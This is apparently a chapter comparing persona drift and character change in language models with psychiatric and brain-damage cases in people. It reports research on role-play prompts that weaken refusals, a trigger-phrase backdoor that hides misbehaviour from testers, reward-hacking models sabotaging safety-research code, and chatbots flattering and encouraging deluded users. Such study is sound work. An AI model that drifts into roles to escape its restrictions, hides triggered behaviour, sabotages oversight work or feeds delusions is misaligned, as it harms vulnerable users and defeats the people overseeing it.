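In models whose weights are public, researchers can now detect when a model is becoming more inclined to flatter or make things up. They do this with persona vectors, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to single traits. *The Assistant Axis* mapped whole characters in three open models: Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3.

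The researchers listed 275 roles, from lawyer and gamer to ghost and swarm. For each role they wrote five instructions and combined them with 240 questions, such as what the character thinks of people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer fully adopted the role, partly adopted it while still mentioning that the speaker was an AI, or ignored it. The researchers discarded the answers that ignored the role and averaged the model's internal activity over the rest, representing each role as a point in the space of possible activity.

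They then looked for the directions along which the points differed most. The main one ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and hermits to reviewers, consultants and analysts, and the roles fell in almost the same order along it in all three models. When the models answered as themselves, their activity lay very close to the consultants' end of this direction and somewhere in the middle of the other main ones. The main direction is close to the *assistant axis*, the difference between the default character and the average role.

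Steering a model along the axis changed who it claimed to be. When the researchers told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo. When they told it that it was a debugger and steered it further, it said it prayed to the god of the code. Llama and Gemma also became mystical and theatrical under strong steering.

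Steering along the same direction also affected base models. When researchers steered one towards the assistant end and had it complete "My job is to", it described the work of a therapist or consultant more often and a religious purpose less often. The assistant therefore seems to be built largely from human characters already in the model, which counts somewhat against treating it as a mask over something wholly alien.

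### What moves a model, and what holds it in place

A model can also move along the axis without any steering. In tests, other models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near their usual position while helping with code or editing text. They drifted away from it when the user talked about emotional difficulties, pressed them about their own nature, or asked them to write in a particular voice.

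The user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply would fall on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written, with little sign of a mood that builds up and resists change. In one case, a user told Qwen to play a broker who arranged insider trading, and Qwen complied. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activity returned to the normal range. It then refused about half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport.

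Drift makes harmful answers more likely. The researchers gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful request. The further its first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often it complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. The role itself also made a difference, as the demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel even though both lie about equally far from the assistant.

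To hold a model in place, the researchers used *activation capping*. At each token, they changed the activity *h* by the rule

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 8, the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3*v* and moves the position back to 5. Ordinary steering pushes all the time, but the cap acts only when the model strays.

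The researchers set the cap near the assistant's typical position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that used a role to get round the models' restrictions. Scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

They also replayed troubling conversations with the cap on. Without it, Qwen had told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're touching the edges of something real". With the cap, it was more doubtful about the user's theories and encouraged healthier behaviour. Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the cap it recognised the user's distress. The replays used the same user messages whatever the model replied, though, and a real user might have responded differently to a calmer chatbot.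 None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and none reasoned privately before answering.

### Chatbots as therapy clients

Therapy-like conversations in which the user is the client move a model away from its usual character. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles. They told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that the models were the clients, promised to keep them safe, and asked them questions meant for human patients, about early life, relationships, failure and the future.

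Gemini described pre-training as waking up in a room where a billion televisions were on at once. It described the people who rated its answers as strict parents, and tests of its safeguards as betrayals by people who had pretended to be friendly. Grok described frustration with invisible walls, while ChatGPT was more guarded and described the strain of having to refuse people. The questions had not described training as a childhood or a punishment. Anthropic's Claude repeatedly declined to act as a therapy client and turned the conversation back to the researcher's wellbeing.

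The researchers also gave the chatbots psychiatric questionnaires, including the Dissociative Experiences Scale. People taking it rate how often they have experiences such as finding themselves somewhere with no idea how they got there, and their score is the average of these ratings, from 0 to 100. In people, a score of 30 or more may indicate a dissociative disorder.

| Chatbot | One question at a time | Whole questionnaire at once |
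|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 88 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 12 | 39 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 0 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 23 | 0 |

When the same questions were presented differently, Grok's score rose from the bottom of the scale to above the threshold, while ChatGPT's fell. A test whose results changed this much with presentation would be useless for diagnosing patients. Some questions may also have accurate answers with no clinical meaning, since a model without memory does begin every conversation without knowing how it got there.

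In an expanded version from July 2026, the researchers tested whether the stories were more than a role the models had picked up from the conversation. They ran 525 sessions and counted themes such as training, constraint, evaluation, shame and fear of replacement. If the models had gradually adopted a distressed character during the conversation, the themes should have been rare in the first answer and mostly absent when each question was asked in a new conversation. The first answers contained just as many themes whether or not the history was kept, and clearing it made little difference overall. The themes did become more frequent over long conversations. Telling the models that their account was wrong had no detectable effect. The researchers concluded that the models have a stable way of describing themselves, organised around a conflict between being useful and being restricted.

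The story sounded more emotional when the therapist was warm. The researchers ended some sessions with a seven-question anxiety test, on which the moderate range for people starts at 10 out of 21. The average score was 13.1 with a warm therapist and 0.04 with a neutral interviewer, although the models recognised the test in every session. When the models had to write in the third person about themselves and avoid emotional language, shame disappeared from their answers, but 60 per cent of the answers still mentioned training.

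The parts of the models' self-descriptions that stay the same when the therapist's manner changes are mostly true. Engineers trained these models, evaluate them and will replace them, and an accurate self-description would mention this. The parts that resemble illness appear or disappear depending on the questioner. Khadangi and colleagues are probably right that the models give a consistent account of themselves, but it does not follow that the models have a consistent inner conflict.

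### A psychiatrist's assessment of Claude

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, includes an assessment by an outside psychiatrist, who talked to an early version of the model for about 20 hours, in blocks of four to six hours, each within a single conversation. The psychiatrist encouraged the model to say whatever came to mind, a technique meant to bring out hidden conflicts.

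The psychiatrist found no psychosis or severe personality disturbance. The model seemed to have a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with good judgement of what was real, exaggerated worry and a compulsion to comply. Its main concerns were loneliness, lack of continuity between conversations, uncertainty about who it was and a need to earn its worth. The only sign of a more serious disorder was mild *identity diffusion*, an unsettled sense of who one is.

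The psychiatrist also wrote 475 prompts, some emotionally charged and some neutral, to test for psychological defences such as denial or excessive intellectualising. A Claude model judged the answers and found defences in 2 per cent of Mythos Preview's, 4 per cent of Opus 4.6's and 15 per cent of Claude Opus 4's. Anthropic calls the whole assessment exploratory.

A need to earn their worth also appeared in the therapy sessions with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. It could come from something all assistants share, such as training that rewards usefulness, or from what people have often written about them. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the welfare of AI systems, separately interviewed the Anthropic model. It found that the model's statements about itself closely matched Anthropic's document describing its intended character, and that its stated preferences among harmless tasks only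 weakly predicted which tasks it chose. A psychiatrist who has to rely on what a client says would have trouble noticing either pattern.

### Symptoms that activate one another

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, looked for disorder in a model's activity instead of its answers. They started from a theory of mental illness proposed by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a co-author. In this theory, symptoms can sustain one another without an underlying disease. Guilt may cause low mood, which may cause hopelessness, which may then increase the guilt.

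The team studied depression and mania, not dissociation. They found directions in twelve open models for twelve symptoms, including guilt, low self-esteem, grandiosity and risk-seeking. They then asked each model the same 30 questions about these symptoms 50 times. When answering a question, the model could see its previous answers to the other 29 questions but not to that one. They strengthened one symptom by steering during the first 25 rounds and stopped steering for the last 25.

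Strengthening one symptom of depression activated the others, and the same was true of mania, but the two groups of symptoms were only weakly connected. Many of the symptoms persisted after the steering stopped. After an instruction to answer neutrally, the models returned to normal more slowly when several linked symptoms were active than when only one was. This difference was greater in larger models, although they generally followed the instruction better.

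The persistence can be explained by the 29 gloomy answers that each model had just written and was still reading after the steering stopped. A person without depression might also continue them in the same tone. The researchers returned these answers to the model with each new question, whereas a depressed person's thoughts return on their own.

Lee and colleagues argue that if the models were only trying to be consistent, a single symptom should resist correction more than a mixture, because it makes for a more coherent text. This is doubtful. Someone who feels guilty, worthless and hopeless is a more familiar character than someone who feels only guilty, so the mixture may be more coherent. Lee and colleagues also dismiss the idea that the models had adopted a persona, because they consider personas too vague to test. That objection is weaker now that researchers can use the assistant axis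 to measure at least one aspect of a persona. Running both methods on the same model would show whether a "depressed" model has also moved away from its usual character.

### Playing a part or entering a state

The debate over persona shifts in models repeats much of the debate over dissociative identity disorder. Sceptics say that patients learned their symptoms from *Sybil* and from therapists' expectations. The same imitation confound applies to models, because their training data contains far more such stories than any patient has read. Recent models' training data probably includes accounts of Sydney too.

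Several findings support the view that a model is only playing a role. Researchers derived the assistant axis from the answers of models told to act out roles, so a model that drifts along it is becoming more like a model that is acting. Ordinary questions bring it back to the assistant persona. The anxiety scores rose and fell with the therapist's warmth, much as Spanos would have predicted for human patients.

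On the other hand, the shift affects more than the words of the role. It also changes how the model responds to later requests unrelated to the role, and capping the model's activity makes harmful answers rarer. In that respect, the model differs from an actress playing a drunk.

Spanos's account of role-taking fits these results better than treating the behavior as either pretending or illness. A model can adopt a character because the conversation suggests it, and the character can still alter everything that follows. The difference between knowingly playing a part and being absorbed in it may be measurable. Without steering, Qwen could answer as an economist and still say that it was a language model, but with moderate steering it claimed a human birthplace.

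It is unclear whether the steered model still had the information that it was a language model but stopped using it. Huntjens's experiment suggests a way to find out. While the model claims to be an economist from São Paulo, researchers could ask it indirect questions that a language model would answer differently from a person, or check whether the concept of a language model was still active inside it. If it was, the model would resemble the patients whose reaction times showed that they recognised what they claimed not to know.

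A patient with dissociative identity disorder switches between identities that differ in name, history and manner, and a model may also change all three. The patient may also have dissociative amnesia, so that one identity reports no memory of what another did that morning. Models have no real counterpart to this. A model that changes character halfway through a conversation can still read everything its earlier character wrote, and what it loses when the conversation ends does not depend on which character was speaking.

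Dissociative identity disorder most resembles persona shifts in language models on the point where the human evidence is most disputed. If Spanos is right, an expectant listener can bring out a new identity in a person or a model. The parallel fails if the disorder comes from childhood trauma, because a model's account of a painful upbringing is not evidence that training hurt it. Evidence from models cannot settle the dispute about people, because models may be much more suggestible than patients.

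No part of a model is known to do what the slow rhythm seems to do in mice. Detached-sounding remarks are also poor evidence of depersonalisation in a model. For example, Eleos reported that Claude Mythos Preview usually said it had "something that functions like" a feeling. This careful phrase reflects Anthropic's uncertainty and was probably learned in training.

Treatment for dissociative identity disorder usually takes years of psychotherapy, often aimed at getting the identities to cooperate or merge. A model that has shifted persona can return to its usual one after just a request for a checklist, a cap on its internal activity or a new conversation. Depersonalisation caused by ketamine is a closer parallel in this respect, because it also ends when the cause is removed.

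## Brain damage that changes character and small interventions that change a model

A persona shift usually ends with the conversation that produced it. But brain damage can change a person's character for life, and brief extra training can make a lasting change to a model's character. Most abilities may survive in either case, so a person or model that now behaves badly may still be able to explain why the behaviour is wrong.

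### Patient EVR

*Impaired social response reversal* (2000) describes patient EVR as probably the best-documented case of this kind. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) summarises his history. He was prudent and responsible until the age of 35, when an operation to remove a tumour damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. Damage to this region, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, also weakens the skin's response to familiar faces. After the operation, he was too disorganised and unreliable to keep his job. He went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, his long marriage ended, and after a brief relationship with a disreputable partner he had to move in with his parents.

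EVR still scored normally or better on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning. Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge in a Patient with Acquired Sociopathy*, tested whether he had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They presented him with awkward social situations and asked what a person could do and what would follow from each choice. He answered as well as healthy people did. Antonio Damasio later described a patient like him who listed many sensible options and then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

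Other patients with similar damage do worse on tests of social knowledge. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports that 20 of them were worse than healthy volunteers at reading emotion from people's expressions, while nine patients with damage higher up on the side of the frontal lobes were not. In an experiment that Schneider and Koenigs review, patients also offered fewer workable solutions to everyday problems, such as having no money to pay a restaurant bill. Some of their bad conduct may therefore come from missing knowledge, although EVR's case shows that conduct can fail even when the knowledge survives.

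A laboratory card game shows the failure. Players choose from four decks, and each card wins or loses money. In the original version, ten cards from a bad deck win $1,000 and lose $1,250, while ten from a good deck win $500 and lose $250. The totals are hard to track, but healthy players gradually move to the good decks. Their skin also starts to conduct electricity better just before they reach for a bad deck, as if they were anticipating a loss. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and do not show this skin response.

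Damasio's group took this to mean that the patients lack a bodily warning about future consequences. Others argue that the patients cannot keep track of what something is worth to them. After eating their fill of one food, healthy people switch to another, but the patients keep choosing the first. The patients may also prefer apples to pears and pears to plums, yet choose plums over apples. On either account, EVR could describe his options correctly but could not weigh them properly when he had to choose.

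### A tumour and a drug

Damage of this kind can also lead to crime. *From Neuroscience to Law* describes a 40-year-old man with no previous record of sexual interest in children. He began to collect pornography, some of it involving children, and was convicted of making advances to his young stepdaughter. He later went to hospital with a headache. There he propositioned the nurses, said he was afraid he would rape his landlady, and seemed unconcerned when he wet himself. A scan showed a tumour displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe.

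After surgeons removed the tumour, he completed a treatment programme for sexual compulsion and went home. About a year later the headaches and the secret collecting returned, and a scan showed that the tumour had grown back. His symptoms then subsided again. This pattern is better evidence that the tumour caused the behaviour than a single change after an operation, because the behaviour is unlikely to have come and gone twice with the tumour by coincidence.

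It is less clear what the tumour did to him. Jeffrey Burns, one of the neurologists who treated him, told CBS News that it might have released urges the man already had, but that nobody could know. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases in which sexual offending against children began after brain damage. He thinks they look more like a general loss of impulse control than a real change in sexual interest. The man's behaviour towards the nurses fits that view.

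Drugs can have similar effects without destroying any tissue. People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that produce dopamine, and many take dopamine agonists, which mimic it. The drugs help them move, but also act on the brain's reward pathways. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) lists pathological gambling, hypersexuality, impulsive shopping and binge-eating among the effects associated with these drugs.

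According to *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, between 1.7 and 6.1 per cent of people with Parkinson's disease gamble pathologically, compared with a lifetime figure of 0.9 to 2.5 per cent in the general public. These ranges overlap, and estimates for impulse control disorders of all kinds vary even more, from 2.6 to 34.8 per cent in the studies that Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*. Comparing Parkinson's patients by medication is more useful. In 2010, Weintraub and colleagues studied 3,090 patients and found an impulse control disorder in 17.1 per cent of those taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent of the others.

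Most patients who take the drugs do not start gambling. The risk is higher for patients who developed Parkinson's disease young, score high on impulsivity, have been depressed, or have a personal or family history of alcohol or drug abuse. Similar factors predict gambling problems in people without the disease. The compulsions usually weaken when doctors reduce the dose or change the drug. Together, these findings suggest that the drugs act on tendencies that differ from person to person.

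### Mapping crime in the brain

The man's tumour lay close to the region that EVR lost, but other people have turned to crime after damage elsewhere. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, looked for something in common among 17 published cases in which the crimes began after a brain lesion or, in two cases, stopped after doctors treated it. Twelve of the patients committed violent crimes. Nine lesions lay in the lower and middle parts of the frontal lobes, but at least seven did not reach the ventromedial and orbitofrontal regions.

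The researchers traced each lesion onto a standard map of the brain. Using scans of healthy people at rest, they looked for places where activity rose and fell with activity at the lesion site. All 17 sites were connected in this way to the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. The shared network was linked to regions that healthy people use for moral judgement, valuing things and thinking about other people's minds, but not to regions associated with empathy or cognitive control. Another 23 cases, in which it was uncertain whether the lesion came before the crimes, gave nearly the same result.

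In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that this method, called lesion network mapping, tends to give the same network for every disorder. VU Amsterdam, van den Heuvel's university, explains that the method draws repeatedly on one standard map of connections, so even randomly generated "lesions" produce much the same network. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports the reply from Michael Fox, who helped develop the method and was one of Darby's co-authors. Fox and a colleague say that statistical tests against other disorders solve the problem and that their reanalysis supports this, but van den Heuvel disagrees.

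Darby and colleagues did run such a test, comparing their cases with lesions that cause four other syndromes. But *The origins of evil* re-examined the same 17 lesions using scans of people performing tasks, and found that the maps for individual lesions overlapped by no more than 29.4 per cent. *Forensic neuropathology* (2026) describes some support from a study of nerve pathways. Kletenik and colleagues found damage to a tract leading to the orbital frontal cortex in 17 patients with criminal behaviour, though these may be largely the same published cases. An expert commenting for the Science Media Centre said that doctors tend to write up a criminal's brain lesion only when it seems connected to the crime. The history of the man with the tumour is better evidence than the network.

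Even if the network is real, it would not make crime predictable. In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, 25 of 30 patients with reported criminal behaviour had lesions that fell in a group centred on the ventromedial region, but so did 22 aggressive patients with no reported crimes. Fox told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that nobody yet knew how well the approach could predict behaviour.

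### Knowing better and doing worse

EVR's good answers and bad decisions resemble an example that Yudkowsky and Soares stress in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ChatGPT would say, if asked, that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful and wrong, but hours into a conversation with a psychotic person, it would encourage their delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as early evidence that a system can know what friendliness requires without acting in a friendly way.

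They suggest that the model may have the knowledge when it answers a question about psychosis but lose access to it in a long conversation. They also suggest that it may have learned to pursue something other than the user's good, such as a certain kind of satisfaction or an upbeat tone. They think a peculiar mixture of such drives is more likely, but say they can only speculate.

A gap between knowledge and conduct does not in itself make a mind alien, since EVR had one after brain damage and healthy people have one every day. In a small 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students across a campus, some of them to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan. Each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. About 63 per cent of those with time to spare offered help, but only 10 per cent of those who thought they were late did. Preparing a talk on the parable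 made no clear difference.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the cause of the gap is what matters. The students were in a hurry, EVR could not weigh his options, and none of them had a strange goal. The chatbot's errors all lean towards agreeing with the user, which suggests it learned to do this. OpenAI gave some support to that reading in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. It said it had given too much weight to users' immediate approval, including thumbs-up ratings.

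Flattering people for approval is a familiar human vice, so the behaviour is poor evidence of alien drives. It does support the more modest claim that training can instil a habit the company did not want, even in a model whose own answers condemn it. EVR's case gives little reason to dismiss that worry, since his family could not rely on his good answers either.

A reminder in the middle of the conversation should improve the conduct of a model that has lost access to what it knows, but it should do less to change a learned habit of seeking approval. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the lost-access explanation, because a model trained to state ethical principles when interrupted also behaved better when nobody interrupted it. Newer models often do better with deluded users without a reminder, so the gap between what a model knows and how it acts is not a fixed property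 of language models.

### How one bad habit spreads

Flattery resembles the behaviour that training rewarded, but in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found a change of character that went far beyond the training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or the relationship between people and machines.

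The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or whom it would invite to a dinner party. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were malicious. Some said that AI should enslave humans, some praised Nazi leaders, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. The rate was considerably lower on a larger set of questions, and an open model trained on the same examples gave malicious answers about 5 per cent of the time. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50 per cent.

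The control experiments suggest that the model learned from the apparent purpose of the flawed code, not just from the code itself. Training on secure code had no such effect, so fine-tuning on code was not itself the cause. When the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user explain that the flaws were for a computer security class, malicious answers almost disappeared. In another version, the training examples contained flaws only when the user's message included a certain trigger phrase. The finished model was malicious only when the phrase was present, so someone testing it without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

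A plausible explanation for Betley and colleagues' results is that a model's assistant is one character among many. Someone who secretly plants flaws in a stranger's program is probably not a nice person, so training a model to do this also makes it more likely to say other things such a person might say. Writing bad code as a teacher for a class suggests a different kind of character.

Later work simplified the experiment and made the effect stronger. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports instead of code. Up to 40 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 99 per cent were coherent, so the models were not simply breaking down. Even a model with half a billion weights showed the effect.

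The team could also produce it with a very small change. If *W* is the table of weights in one part of one layer, they left it as it was and trained only two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, so that the layer used

*W*′ = *W* + *b a*<sup>T</sup>.

For incoming activity *x*, this adds (*a* · *x*) *b* to the layer's usual output. The list *a* determines when the change has an effect, and *b* determines which way it pushes the model. Together they held at most tens of thousands of numbers, in a model with 14 billion weights.

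In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a second network to split GPT-4o's activity into features, and compared them before and after the harmful training. One feature, which they called "toxic persona", had become much more active. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards this feature produced malicious answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced them. The feature existed before the harmful training, much as the directions for other character traits do.

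The OpenAI team brought the misaligned model's malicious answers back to almost nothing by fine-tuning it on only about 120 examples of correct code. Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, took a single direction from one misaligned model and removed it from others trained on different bad advice, which eliminated most of their misalignment.

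Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more persistent case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began to behave badly in other ways. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Further training with human feedback in ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it worked more independently. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, although the model still cheated. This agrees with Betley and colleagues' result for the computer security class.

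### Training a model to choose as a patient might

Non-malicious habits can spread in a similar way. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) tried to produce counterparts of depression and paranoia in two open models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion.

For each disorder, another language model wrote 1,000 everyday scenes, with healthy responses and unhealthy ones based on the criteria in a standard psychiatric manual. In a scene from the paranoia set, a neighbour looks at your house, and an unhealthy response is to close the blinds because you think the neighbour is monitoring you. The model in training saw two healthy and two unhealthy responses and had to reply with only the number of an unhealthy one, so its training never involved writing gloomy or suspicious sentences.

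Milano and Marocco then gave the models the beginnings of sentences. After "I feel", a version trained to make healthy choices assigned "grateful" a probability of 0.40. In the depressed version, the most probable words were "tired", "sad" and "nothing". They also gave the models clinical questionnaires and measured the probability of answers indicating illness. The controls included one model trained to pick responses at random and one trained to pick any negative response, whether or not it matched a disorder.

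| Qwen 2.5 after training on | Probability of depressed answers | Probability of paranoid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed choices | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random choices | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Any negative choices | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The depressed and paranoid models each scored high mainly on the questionnaire for their own disorder, whereas training on general negativity raised both scores. However, the questionnaires had the models choose from a few listed answers, much as they had in training. A model that has learned to pick the unhealthy option in its training scenes would probably do the same on a questionnaire about that disorder.

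The sentence beginnings are a better test, since the models had to produce words. Milano and Marocco measured how far each model's predictions had moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln (*p*<sub>i</sub> / *q*<sub>i</sub>),

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the healthy version gives to word *i* and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the probability in the altered version. If nothing has changed, *D* is zero. For the paranoid Llama, it was 0.83 on personal sentences and 0.22 on unrelated ones, such as a sentence about the capital of France. For the depressed Llama, the figures were 0.88 and 0.50, so training on depressed choices had also disturbed a good deal that had nothing to do with mood. Each figure is an average over only ten sentences.

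When the researchers told Qwen to act paranoid, it kept noting that it was an AI and was not really experiencing paranoia, but the fine-tuned version added no such notes. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, the fine-tuned version described a boss who had gone silent and friends who were spreading rumours. It has no boss, so it was describing a human's life, as Anthropic's shopkeeping model did when it said it would wear a blue blazer. Milano and Marocco did not look inside the models, and they leave open how long the effect would last and whether further training would reverse it. OpenAI easily repaired its misaligned model, which suggests that further training might.

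### Damaging a model on purpose

Because fine-tuning adds a habit while a lesion takes something away, the closest match to brain damage is an experiment like that of Roll and colleagues. They set weights to zero in small models and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia. Every symptom on their list appeared somewhere, but the symptoms did not combine into anything much like a syndrome.

Roll and colleagues compared 306 human texts with 255 from models, using symptom labels that speech and language specialists had assigned. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, while in the models' texts there were only three such pairs. Fifty of the human texts fitted the pattern of a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the models' texts did. In the much larger set that a language model scored, the commonest symptoms also differed:

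| Symptom | Human speech | Output of the language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repeating the same thing over and over | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Drifting off the topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The models may repeat themselves so often partly because the researchers always took the most probable token, which encourages loops. This method would not explain why damaged models so rarely have trouble finding a word, which is one of the most common complaints after a stroke. A likely reason is that a model always has a most probable next token and never has to search for one.

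The position of the damage also mattered. Lesions in the earliest layers did the most harm to grammar, and problems with meaning also came mainly from damage to the first half of the network. Symptoms resembling hesitation and errors of sound peaked when the damage was about 60 per cent of the way through. Damage in the last 30 per cent of the layers had almost no effect. Models trained as assistants showed 81 per cent fewer symptoms than base models, but in similar proportions, so further training seems to have made them more resistant to damage without reorganising them.

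Language models, like people with Wernicke's aphasia, can be fluent and wrong. *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia* (Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared aphasia with undamaged models, using ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.1, a Japanese version of Llama, and recordings of patients' brain activity at rest.

Their method treats a network's activity as a ball on a hilly surface, which settles in deep valleys and keeps rolling on shallow ground. The researchers measured how often activity moved from one state to another and how long it stayed in each. In patients with receptive aphasia, of which Wernicke's is the best-known type, both measures tended to fall into two separate clusters, and the models showed a similar pattern.

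Takamitsu Watanabe, who led the study, said in the University of Tokyo's *AI overconfidence mirrors human brain condition* (2025) that his team was "not saying chatbots have brain damage". He suggested that models might be locked into rigid internal patterns that limit their use of stored knowledge, as in receptive aphasia. Two summary measures give limited support for this idea, because many different systems could show the same pattern. The initial comparison is also loose, since a patient with Wernicke's aphasia often makes little sense and has trouble understanding others, while a model that invents a reference usually writes a clear sentence and has responded to the right request.

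### A single weight

Language models can lose many of their weights without much harm, but a single weight can be essential. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. The model could no longer write sensible text, and its scores on multiple-choice tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than the crucial one, lowered its scores by no more than a few percentage points.

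The weight is in a feed-forward part of an early layer. It produces a very large value in the model's activity for the first token of the input, and later layers depend on this value. Without it, the model gives far too much probability to words such as "the" and to punctuation marks. When the researchers left the weight at zero but restored the large value by hand, they recovered about 42 per cent of the lost performance. They found a handful of similar weights in other models.

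This seems at first to conflict with Roll and colleagues' finding that damage to one layer of a seven-billion-weight model produced no symptoms. However, their tests on larger models were selective and could have missed a weight of this kind. The model they tested may also not have had one. In addition, the average effect of damage does not reliably predict the worst effect.

Brains tolerate scattered losses well. In 1997, Pakkenberg and Gundersen estimated from cell counts in 94 brains that people lose about a tenth of their cortical neurons between the ages of 20 and 90. Patients with Parkinson's disease typically notice trouble with movement only after losing a large share of their dopamine-producing cells. Even in healthy brains, many synapses often fail to pass a signal on, so a brain that depended on any single one would not work for long.

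Brains have weak points. A small stroke in the brainstem can put someone in a coma or leave them awake but almost completely unable to move. But even a stroke a few millimetres across destroys a very large number of cells and connections, and no known patient has lost the ability to speak because one synapse failed. Language models are unlike brains in this respect, but this is a difference in how they break, and we can learn little from it about what they value.

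### Which patient each model resembles

No pair of cases matches on all four tests.

| Comparison | Behaviour | Conditions | Mechanism | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVR and the chatbot that feeds delusions | Good answers and bad conduct in both, but the chatbot errs towards pleasing the user | A lesion in EVR, ordinary training in the chatbot | Probably different | No known cure for EVR, retraining for the chatbot |
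| The man with the tumour and emergent misalignment | A broad change of conduct, with most abilities intact | A growth in the man, a bad habit learned in training in the model | Possibly the release of something already there | Surgery for the man, a little corrective training for the model |
| Aphasia and lesioned models | The same symptoms, in different combinations | Damage in both | Partly shared at most | Time and speech therapy for patients, restored weights for the model |

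The tumour and the insecure code are the most interesting pair because both may have released tendencies that were already there. Burns could not say whether the tumour created the man's urges or removed his control over them. Researchers could look inside GPT-4o, and they found that the "toxic persona" feature existed before the harmful training. But a tumour presses on tissue regardless of how the patient interprets it, while the model's change depended on what the training examples implied about the assistant. The same insecure code did little harm when the user had a good reason for wanting it.

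For that reason, emergent misalignment may have more in common with how healthy people grow into a role. Someone who cheats customers every day may come to think of himself as a cheat and act like one elsewhere, while a security instructor can demonstrate the same tricks without that effect. Even so, a trainee who wrote insecure code for a few weeks would be very unlikely to start praising Nazi leaders, so neither the patients nor healthy people closely match the breadth of the change in the model.

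The imitation confound affects some of these experiments more than others. A model missing a quarter of the weights in one block is unlikely to be copying case reports of aphasia. If it were, its symptoms would probably look more like the patients'. Imitation probably explains most of emergent misalignment, since stories are full of machines that want to enslave humanity, so a model's speeches about doing this are weak evidence that it secretly wants to. This explanation is less reassuring about the sabotage in Anthropic's test, where the model damaged the work it had been given.

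## Healthy people under extreme conditions and model failures no patient shows

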